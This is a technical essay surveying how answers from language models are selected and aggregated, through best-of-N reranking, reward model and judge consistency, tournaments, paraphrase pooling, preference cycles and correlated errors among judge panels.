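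Best-of-N reranking compares answers to one prompt only. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every best-of-N choice unchanged. The paper tests six open reward models by subtracting a different constant from each prompt's scores. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the answers selected when taking the top 30% from all prompts together. Scores for different prompts may therefore not be comparable, even if the scorer ranks the answers to each prompt coherently.

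### What the generator still decides

The scorer can choose only from the answers that the generator model writes. Suppose the generator writes answer A in 5% of samples, B in 35% and C in 60%, and the scorer ranks A above B and B above C. Best-of-16 returns A in 56% of runs and B in nearly all the others, so two runs disagree about half the time. Every run uses the same ranking and returns B only when the generator never wrote A, but someone who sees only the outputs might mistakenly conclude that the system's preference between A and B keeps changing.

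Drawing more candidates reduces this variation. With N = 100, the system returns A in 99.4% of runs. If the options are known in advance, the system can avoid the variation by scoring each one directly.

### Scores that change between runs or sets

The guarantee fails if an answer's score isn't fixed. If a judge samples a fresh rating for every comparison, the results can form a cycle, as in the previous section's nine-point example. Reusing each answer's first rating prevents this, though the ratings may differ in another run. Averaging several ratings makes the ranking more repeatable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per answer from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 27% and 36% of pairs, respectively, were still tied.

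Reward models that compute a score directly are much steadier. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers with three such models on a different type of processor and at a different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher.

A score can also depend on the other candidates. The inputs to Marina and colleagues' scorer include how common an answer is relative to the most common one and how close its meaning is to the average of all the candidates. Suppose a simpler scorer placed answers on a line and preferred the one closest to the average. With three copies of A at 0 and two of B at 4, the average is 1.6 and A wins. Adding two copies of C at 5 would move the average to about 2.6, and B would win. This reversal between A and B when C is added is called menu dependence. Plurality voting has the same weakness because it scores each answer by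 its frequency among the candidates.

Developers let a candidate's score depend on the other candidates because this can improve accuracy. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports that a scorer that processed all the candidates jointly gave much better estimates of each one's chance of being correct than scorers that saw one candidate at a time. When a question has a right answer, the other candidates are evidence about it, so it may be reasonable for them to change a candidate's score. This is harder to justify for questions of taste.

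### Rewording the answer or the prompt

A reward model scores text, so it may give different scores to two phrasings of the same answer. Its choices still fit a single ranking of texts, but they may not fit any ranking of the answers those texts express. For example, it might score answer A above answer B in one phrasing and B above A in another.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models for this. They altered pairs of answers from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or renaming variables in a program. Accuracy fell substantially for models of every type and size, in many cases to below chance. The mathematics problems showed one likely cause, because the better answer originally always gave its result in a box and the worse one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues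 swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, which suggests that the models had partly learned to reward the box.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and a paraphrase of it. On ordinary conversations, this reduced the average loss of accuracy from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The penalty also helped with alterations that weren't in the training data, but it lowered accuracy on the original answers from 93.6% to 90.5%.

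A scorer's ranking can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected 1,097 tasks, each with four answers in different styles. For each answer, they wrote a prompt that called for its style, along with two paraphrases of that prompt. They counted a scorer as consistent if it ranked all four answers identically under all three versions.

| Scorer | Chooses the better of two answers | Same ranking under all three prompts |
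|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each separately | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each separately | 52.5% | 42.3% |

The small reward model was about as accurate as the much larger judges and far more consistent. But Zhou and Li also shuffled the answers whenever a judge ranked them together, so some of the inconsistency in those rankings may come from the order in which the answers were presented.

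Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results look more reassuring. For seven reward models, paraphrasing the prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores. It accounted for 3% for the Skywork model in the table, although that model's ranking changed 42% of the time in Zhou and Li's test. Both results can be right, because much of the variance in scores is between prompts, which is irrelevant to best-of-N, and Zhou and Li's four answers differ mainly in style, so a small shift may be enough to reorder them. Their test also counts a swap between third and fourth place as a failure, while best-of-N uses only the top-ranked answer.

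### Pairwise judges and knockouts

Scoring candidates separately often fails to distinguish the good ones. *V1* (2026) describes a programming problem on which a judge gave 12 of 16 candidates the maximum score of 10, and the system returned one that was too slow on large inputs. Many systems therefore ask a judge to compare candidates two at a time. This no longer guarantees a single ranking, because the judge's comparisons can form cycles, as an earlier section showed.

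Comparing every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 15. The tournament pairs the candidates at random, drops the loser of each pair, and repeats until one is left. If one candidate would beat all the others, it wins regardless of the draw. If there is a cycle at the top, the draw can decide the winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With three candidates, one skips the first round, and that candidate always wins. If C skips it, A eliminates B and then loses to C. If A had not been a candidate, B would have beaten C.

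A knockout still limits the effect of cycles on the final choice. Its winner beats every other candidate, either directly or through a chain of wins, so it always comes from the top tier described in the section on how likely cycles are.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses several judges for each match. Each judge compares the two candidates on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the candidate that wins on more aspects advances. The judges see each pair in both orders, and if a judge's two verdicts conflict, the system assigns that judge's vote at random. Guan and Du tested the method with three generators on five sets of mathematics, chess and general-knowledge problems, using eight candidates per problem. It gave the best result in 14 of 15 comparisons with self-consistency, a reward model and judges that approved or rejected each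 candidate separately.

An earlier section showed that counting aspects can produce a cycle from three criteria, even when the judges never choose at random. Guan and Du report that strong candidates rarely suffer from an unlucky draw. However, their tests measure the quality of the final answer, and a system can choose good answers without following a single consistent ranking.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove when a knockout finds a right answer. Suppose each candidate is right with probability at least g, and the judge prefers the right answer in any pair of a right and a wrong one with probability at least c, which is above one half. If each match is a majority vote over K comparisons, then

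P(the winner is wrong) ≤ (1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(c − ½)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is right. The second adds up the chance of a wrong verdict over the ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds. With g = 0.2, c = 0.7, N = 16 and K = 75, the bound is 3.8%, and the procedure takes 1,125 comparisons.

The assumption about c rules out harmful cycles. Right answers may still beat one another in a cycle, but with enough votes per comparison, every right answer beats every wrong one. A single wrong answer that the judge consistently prefers to right ones breaks the assumption. Chen and colleagues therefore also propose a league, in which each candidate faces K random opponents and the one with the highest share of wins is chosen. The league tolerates some consistent mistakes by the judge. But a candidate's share of wins depends on its opponents, so the league is menu-dependent in the same way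 as the Borda rule.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

A scorer that gives each answer one point per word is coherent, and best-of-N with this scorer returns the longest answer. Real scorers are better, but picking the highest-scoring answer also selects for the scorer's mistakes, an effect known as over-optimisation.

Suppose 10% of a model's samples are right and get a high score, 89.9% are wrong and get a low score, and 0.1% are wrong but get the highest score. The scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one 99.9% of the time. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the candidates include at least one right answer and none of the wrong answers that get the highest score.

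| N | Upper bound on the divergence | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 94% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 36% |

The system uses the same ranking in every row, but by 1,024 candidates it has become more likely than not to find at least one of the scorer's mistakes.

Random error in the scores doesn't necessarily cause such a decline. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, half of the winner's lead over the average score reflects better quality, so a larger N keeps improving the answer. With N = 16, the winner's true quality is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. A decline requires errors concentrated among the highest scores.

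In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this by using one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and training smaller reward models to imitate it. When they selected answers with a smaller model, the large model's score for those answers could rise at first and then fall as the divergence above grew. The score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of that divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model.

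Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, supply a theory. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary samples, R the range of possible quality, and C a number that is larger the more rarely the generator writes good answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of those good answers by at most

RC/N + √(N · ε²).

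The first term shrinks as N grows, because good answers become more likely to appear. The second grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as in a single sample, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns can be as high as Nε². Balancing the terms gives a best N proportional to ε^(−2/3), so cutting the scorer's error to one eighth raises the best N about fourfold. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow like √N in the worst cases.

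In their experiments with the small model Phi-3-Mini, the results depended heavily on the scorer. With 8,192 candidates for each grade-school mathematics problem, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with single samples, while one with 7 billion parameters raised it by 13.1%.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't get worse in this way. It accepts a candidate at random, with a probability that increases the further the candidate's score is above a threshold. This limits how much the method can raise any answer's probability, however many candidates the system draws. With the weakest reward model, accuracy was 0.9% above that of single samples instead of 5.6% below. The method loses some coherence, since the system may return B when A is also a candidate with a higher score.

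In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models chose among 128 of their own answers. Judging candidates together ranked them better than judging them separately, but more judging did not close the gap to a perfect choice. Repeated judging averages out a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones, and the paper found a bias that remained even in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Adding scores to votes

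Score-weighted voting combines best-of-N with self-consistency. It adds the scores of all samples that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If ten samples answer 12 with a score of 0.5 each and one answers 15 with a score of 0.9, best-of-N returns 15 and the weighted vote returns 12.

Some versions weight each sample by exp(s/T), where s is its score and T is a temperature. At a very high temperature, all samples count equally, as in self-consistency. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring sample outweighs all the others, as in best-of-N.

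Weighted voting offers some protection against rare scorer mistakes. In the over-optimisation example, correct samples are 100 times as common as the faulty samples that get the top score. If all the correct samples share one final answer, a faulty answer would need a score more than 100 times as high to win a vote over many samples.

But the vote also brings back menu dependence, because answer frequencies depend on which options are available. With many samples, the winner is the answer with the highest product of frequency and average score. The next table uses the frequencies from the section on plurality voting and fixed scores of 0.50 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C.

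| Options offered | A: frequency × score | B: frequency × score | C: frequency × score | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200 | 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.193 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | A | B |
| A and B | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200 | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.330 | – | B | B |

With enough candidates, best-of-N returns B in both cases because the scorer ranks B first. The weighted vote switches from A to B when C is removed, although no score has changed.

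It is less clear which method is more accurate. Marina and colleagues cite a study in which weighting votes by the model's confidence matched ordinary self-consistency with over 40% fewer samples, whereas Althoubi found that such weights almost never changed the result of an eight-sample vote. Both reward models and voting eventually stop benefiting from more samples; in an earlier study quoted by Bay and Yearick, they levelled off after several hundred.

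## Pooling over paraphrases, option orders and framings

Drawing more samples from one prompt averages out random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias that the prompt creates. Suppose a judge picks answer A over answer B 70% of the time when A comes first and 20% of the time when B does. Averaged over both orders, it picks A only 45% of the time. If A always comes first, a majority vote over 25 samples picks A 98% of the time, so voting makes the effect of position more repeatable.

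Scores have the same problem. Suppose each wording of a question shifts the average score by a random amount with variance τ², and samples from one wording vary around that average with variance σ². With M wordings and n samples of each, the variance of the overall mean is

τ²/M + σ²/(Mn).

Drawing more samples of each wording reduces only the variance that comes from sampling, not the variance between wordings. If both variances are 1, the average of 25 samples of one wording has a variance of 1.04, while the average of one sample from each of 25 wordings has a variance of 0.08. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses a similar split to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the phrasing of a question.

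Whether prompts or repeated sampling account for more of the variance depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 11%. For the quantity of output, the figures were 4% and 34%. Some of those prompts gave the model a persona or restricted its format, so paraphrases of a single prompt would probably account for less.

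Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 11 samples were enough for a vote to match the 50-sample verdict 95% of the time. But when Yagubyan switched to an equivalent prompt template on ten of the questions, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases (25%). This is a small sample, and some of the five may have been near-ties.

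Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compared repetition with reordering. Six open judge models rated texts from 1 to 5, using a prompt that listed a description of each score. The judges chose scores at particular places in the list more often than others. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last-listed score 31% of the time and the first-listed score 12% of the time, although every score appeared equally often in every place.

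Averaging over ten orders brought the ratings closer to human ones. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8% of that gain, while three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%. The repeats ran at temperature zero, where repeating could add little, but the bias was about as strong at every temperature up to 1. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

### Averaging over transformed prompts

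The remedy is to ask the question in every form that should make no difference, and to average the results. For two options, the pooled choice probability is

p̄(A,B) = ½ · [p(A,B | A first) + p(A,B | B first)].

Averaging over both orders makes the result exactly independent of order, because the system sends the same two prompts and gets the same average whichever order a user starts with.

The average also recovers the preference the model would have without position bias, if we further assume that coming first multiplies either option's odds by the same factor f. Let r be the odds of A over B without the bias. A's odds are then rf when A comes first, and B's odds are f/r when B comes first. The pooled probability of A is above one half exactly when rf is greater than f/r, which means r is above 1. This holds even if f differs from pair to pair, so if the odds without the bias would give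 a ranking, the pooled majorities give the same ranking.

A strong bias still makes the preference harder to detect. If r is 1.5 and f is 20, A would win 60% of the time without the bias but wins only 52% of the time averaged over both orders. The system then needs roughly six times as many samples to pick the winner as reliably, even if it divides them evenly between the orders.

The system doesn't need to know the size or direction of the bias, which is useful because both vary. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where models judged each pair in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the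 second answer there, by 273 to 27, but Yagubyan found that it usually favoured the first.

Averaging over every order soon takes a lot of computation as options are added, since five options have 120 orders. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues used ten orders: the five rotations of the list and the five rotations of its reverse. Each score appears in each position twice, which cancels any effect that depends only on position, but not effects that depend on which scores are next to each other. Ten random orders worked about as well, with no detectable difference in 10 of 12 comparisons.

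Averaging over one feature of the prompt leaves biases from other features in place. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for ratings on several criteria at once, moving a criterion within the list could change its average rating by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

A question's paraphrases can't all be listed, so a system can only sample them, usually by asking a model to reword the question. Two users who word the same question differently will get different sets of paraphrases. Their averaged answers should move closer together as the sets grow, if the rewording model produces much the same mix from either wording. Even then, the result is an average over the phrasings that this model tends to write.

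### Pooling before or after the decision

A system can average the probabilities from all prompts and then decide, or decide on each prompt and then count the decisions. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 on three prompts. Counting decisions favours A by two to one, but the average probability is 0.40, which favours B.

With only two option orders, counting decisions produces a tie whenever the two decisions disagree. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how this affects accuracy using Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned and then judged each comparison a win, a tie or a loss. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, where a tie counts as half right. Averaging the probabilities across orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. So when the orders disagreed, the more confident verdict was often right.

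If the system uses the average verdict (with a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1) instead of the most likely one, accuracy is 73.2% whether it pools the two distributions first or averages their separate means, because both methods give a result with the same sign. When the system reports only the most likely verdict, pooling first raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because it declares a winner in doubtful cases.

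Averaging first also gives more weight to prompts that produce confident answers, so a wording that makes the model confident for an irrelevant reason can outweigh several others.

### Order-independent but cyclic

A model can make the same choices among three options under every framing, and those choices can still form a cycle. The two framings might be "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?", with the answers to the second question reversed.

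| | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | ABC |
| Framing 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | CAB |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Cycle |

Each framing gives a ranking, and the average is the same whichever framing a user chooses. But the average preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with at least 65% of the samples. Both framings favour A over B. They disagree about the other two pairs, and on each of those the average follows the framing with the more one-sided split.

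Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't help here. It avoids cycles when each framing follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but framing 1 doesn't follow it, since a p(A,B) and p(B,C) of 0.9 would require a p(A,C) of nearly 0.99. Counting decisions gives a majority for A over B and ties on the other two pairs, which doesn't fit a ranking either.

Averaging across framings can also produce a cycle when each framing is a mixture of orderings. If two thirds of samples follow ABC under one framing and CAB under the other, and the remaining third follow BCA under both, each framing has a majority ranking. But averaged over the two framings, 2/3 of samples prefer A to B, 2/3 prefer B to C, and only 1/3 prefer A to C, which is Condorcet's cycle again.

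Tests of judges therefore need to measure the two properties separately. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses one score for how often a verdict changes when the answers swap places, and another for the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

### Averages that fit a ranking when the parts don't

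Conversely, averaging can produce a ranking from choices that had none. Wasson and colleagues found this in a study of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They gave the model one-sentence descriptions of two violations and asked which was morally worse. One violation of physical care was a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and one violation of loyalty was a US ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans.

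The violations came in six blocks of decreasing severity, one for each principle. Each block had 21 pairs, and Wasson and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models, or 60 in all. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the model, so there was no sampling error. All the models ran without reasoning.

They checked whether each set satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and so fitted a single ranking, whether the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and whether the set fitted a mixture of orderings.

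| Model | Sets with one ranking | Sets with one ranking at 90% | Sets that fit a mixture | Ranking after averaging all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

Only about one in 400 possible patterns of 21 choices fits a ranking, so chance would produce far fewer than 36 of 60. But reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or which principles formed a cycle, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block.

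Some changes were almost complete reversals. In one block, Llama 4's choices fitted a ranking in each option order, but the two rankings disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs. For each of those 20 pairs, then, the model favoured the same position, first or second, in both orders. In such a case, a fit to one ranking is weak evidence of moral priorities. A model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking if researchers present every pair in the order of one fixed list, because its choices then follow the list.

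Two of the four unchanged results were cycles. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a cycle among interrupting a mayor's speech, insulting a woman's looks and, for a former general, refusing to buy American products. The cycle appeared in both orders. Averaging over the orders cannot remove such a cycle, because each of its three majority preferences is the same in both orders.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of orderings, though none fitted a ranking at 90%. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, and the rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini were identical. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. (The paper's text names GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking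 matches its fourth block in both orders.)

Llama 4, by contrast, violated transitivity more often after averaging, in 11 of its 35 triples of principles compared with at most five in any single set. One possible reason is that opposite position effects cancelled out and left many pairs close to even.

### Does the ranking belong to the model?

Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created the ranking rather than revealing an existing one. The lack of a match with any single set is not strong evidence for this on its own. If a model had one ranking and each set added a little noise, most sets would have a few neighbouring principles in the wrong order, and the average might match the true ranking without matching any set. Seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, so requiring an exact match is a strict test. DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differ from one of the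 model's own sets by one swap of neighbouring principles.

Other results in the study support the conclusion better. A little noise wouldn't reverse 20 of 21 choices. None of Gemini's sets fitted a mixture of orderings, although their average did. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so the average fits whenever all the sets do. But it can also fit when none of them do, so its fit is weak evidence about the separate sets.

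The 12 sets also mix different questions, because the two orders are equivalent but the six blocks describe different acts. Averaging over the blocks assumes that each act stands for its principle, but the acts differ in severity. In the severity ratings listed in the paper, human volunteers rated the violation of physical care as worse than the violation of loyalty in every block. Averaged over the six blocks, these ratings put the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. GPT-5.2's and Gemini's averaged ranking is the same except that emotional care and liberty are swapped. The models may have been responding mainly to how bad the acts were rather than to which principles they violated.

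A developer can check how much an averaged ranking depends on the choice of prompts by repeatedly splitting the prompts at random into two halves and averaging each half separately. If the halves keep producing the same ranking, the ranking is at least a stable feature of how the model responds to prompts of that kind. Otherwise, it depends on which prompts the developer included.

A stable average describes only a system that does the averaging, and a single answer from GPT-5.2 may contradict it. If a program stores the averaged ranking and answers from it, that ranking is a property of the model, prompts and averaging weights together. Pooling over prompts also can't account for all of a model's inconsistency, since Chawla and colleagues found signs of several rankings even with the wording and order fixed.

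### Gains from pooling over paraphrases

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compared ways of using the same number of calls to Claude 4.5 Haiku on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. All the methods sampled at temperature 0.75 and took a majority vote over two, four or six answers.

| What varies between samples | Questions on which answers disagreed | Average gain over a single answer |
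|---|---|---|
| Only the reasoning (self-consistency) | 22.8% | 0.9 points |
| Typing errors in the question | 37.8% | 1.2 points |
| Paraphrases of the question | 27.4% | 1.8 points |

Paraphrasing beat self-consistency on five of the six benchmarks. Typing errors caused the most disagreement but not the largest gain, which fits the idea that variation helps only if the question keeps its meaning. The benefit was smaller in stronger models. On a multilingual test, paraphrasing added 2.75 percentage points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, which is one question in 400.

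Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report less encouraging results. They tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, with random sampling turned off. Compared with one answer to the original question, a majority vote over the original and its paraphrases lowered accuracy in 39 of 52 combinations of model and benchmark and raised it in only eight. Few of these changes in accuracy were large, but the vote changed the results on many individual questions. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose by 0.1 points, while the vote's result differed from the original on 13.9% of questions.

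The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kozodoi and colleagues combined paraphrasing with random sampling, so part of their gain comes from ordinary self-consistency. On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues voted over grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) rather than answers, so different wrong answers counted together, which removes the main advantage of voting.

The original wording was also unusually favourable. On GSM8K, every model did worse on the paraphrases, by 3.3 to 6.4 points on average, perhaps because the original questions had appeared in training data. A user's own wording is more like one of the paraphrases. The vote improved accuracy on GSM8K for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 points over the average across all wordings.

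Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues collected ten ratings per text from language-model judges, either varying the order of the scores or repeating one order. Varying the order produced ratings that agreed better with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, with the clearest improvements for strongly biased judges. On three benchmarks with four candidate answers per prompt, the top candidate differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may only reflect broken ties, since repeating one order at temperature zero gives mostly whole-number scores.

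### Which prompts count as equivalent

Pooling assumes that all the prompts ought to get the same answer. This is plausible when the prompts differ only in the order of two options, but harder to guarantee for paraphrases. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine a creature from another planet and scores the novelty of the result. One model's mean score was 5.16 under the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 under five rewordings. One rewording adds that the creature evolved on its planet, so a different answer to that version might be reasonable.

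Faghih and colleagues tried to exclude such changes of meaning. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared too many words with the original. They then used the same model to check whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate classifier to check whether each implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, they agreed that the questions were the same in 92% to 98% of cases. A few per cent of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from real differences in meaning.

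Logically equivalent wordings can also push answers in a particular direction. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models leaned towards whichever of the words "more", "less" or "equal" appeared in a comparison problem. Pooling paraphrases that all ask which quantity is more would keep this bias, no matter how many were used. The pool should also include the opposite wording, just as it should include both orders of a pair.

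For questions of value, people may disagree about which framings are equivalent. With two patients and one hospital bed, "Who should get the bed?" and "Whom should we turn away?" describe the same decision. Someone might still think the second question draws attention to a relevant harm, and that we shouldn't simply average the two answers.

The model's answers can't show which prompts belong in the pool. If a developer kept only the prompts that agreed with the original, the pool would appear unbiased but would reproduce any bias in the original prompt. Selecting prompts that produce few cycles, as Huang, Sun and Yang do, also makes the choice of prompts depend on the answers. It is safer to choose the prompts and their weights before seeing any results.

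### How weights decide the result

In the two-framing example, both framings had a weight of one half. Changing the weights can produce either framing's ranking or the cycle.

| Weight of framing 1 | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.15 | CAB |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Cycle |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.55 | ABC |

The result is CAB if framing 1 has less than 20% of the weight, ABC if it has more than 80%, and a cycle in between. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide whether A or C comes first.

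This can happen by accident. If a model writes ten paraphrases and nine use framing 1, weighting the paraphrases equally gives framing 1 a weight of 90%. Giving each group of similar prompts the same weight wouldn't solve this, because the weights would then depend on how the developer draws the groups. The same problem arises with near-duplicate options in a plurality vote.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A beats B under both framings, so it also does in every weighted average. If each framing's majorities form a ranking, the comparisons that come out the same under every framing can't contain a cycle, because that cycle would have to appear in every ranking. A system could commit to these comparisons and tell the user that the others depend on how the question is framed.

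The resulting ranking is incomplete but may still be informative. In all ten of GPT-5.2's sets that fitted a ranking, physical care ranks above fairness, emotional care, authority and loyalty. Sanctity comes first in some of those sets and last in another, so its average rank depends on which sets are included.

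## Mixing different models and letting them debate

If a model makes the same mistake however a question is worded, pooling its answers across prompts can't remove that mistake. Some developers therefore collect answers from several models, hoping that each makes different mistakes. Others let models read one another's answers before a vote. Much of the case for mixing models comes from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, in the same essay as his paradox.

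### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an odd number of voters are each right with probability p, independently of one another. The jury theorem says that as voters are added, the majority's accuracy rises toward a limit of 100% if p is above one half and falls toward a limit of zero if p is below one half.

The reason is that two extra voters can change the result only if the majority led by a single vote. They then correct a wrong majority if both are right, or overturn a right one if both are wrong. A correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely as an overturned right answer, so the extra voters help on balance exactly when p is above one half.

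With nine voters who are each right 68% of the time, the majority is right if at least five of them are. Adding up the chances of five to nine right votes gives about 87%. With 25 voters, the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

### What nine judges are worth

The theorem fails if voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, the share of right votes among n voters has 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance it would have if they were independent. The n votes are then worth only

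n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

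Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may just reflect ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. But on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

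The formula determines the variance of the average vote, and so how much confidence a given split deserves. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.206, so a statistical test that treated their votes as independent would understate this variance by a factor of 2.85.

The formula doesn't give the majority's accuracy. Suppose half of one panel's questions are easy and half are hard, and each judge is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. For a second panel, 10% of the questions are misleading, and each judge is right on only 30% of those and 80% of the rest. In both panels, the judges err independently within each kind of question.

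| | Easy and hard questions | Some misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 75% | 75% |
| Error correlation | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nine judges are worth | 4.6 votes | 4.6 votes |
| Accuracy of a nine-judge majority | 87% | 89% |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | 100% | 90% |

Large votes get hard questions right, but they settle on the wrong answer to every misleading question, where voters do worse than chance. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves more generally that a shared cause of error limits the accuracy of large votes exactly when it can push the voters below chance.

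Kohli therefore estimated the loss of accuracy separately, by simulating judges with the same error rates but independent errors. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need labelled answers to know which judge to pick.

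### When the best model beats the vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar result. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the models also differed widely in accuracy, with scores as low as 57.7%, and a majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter even when errors are independent. For example, if one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

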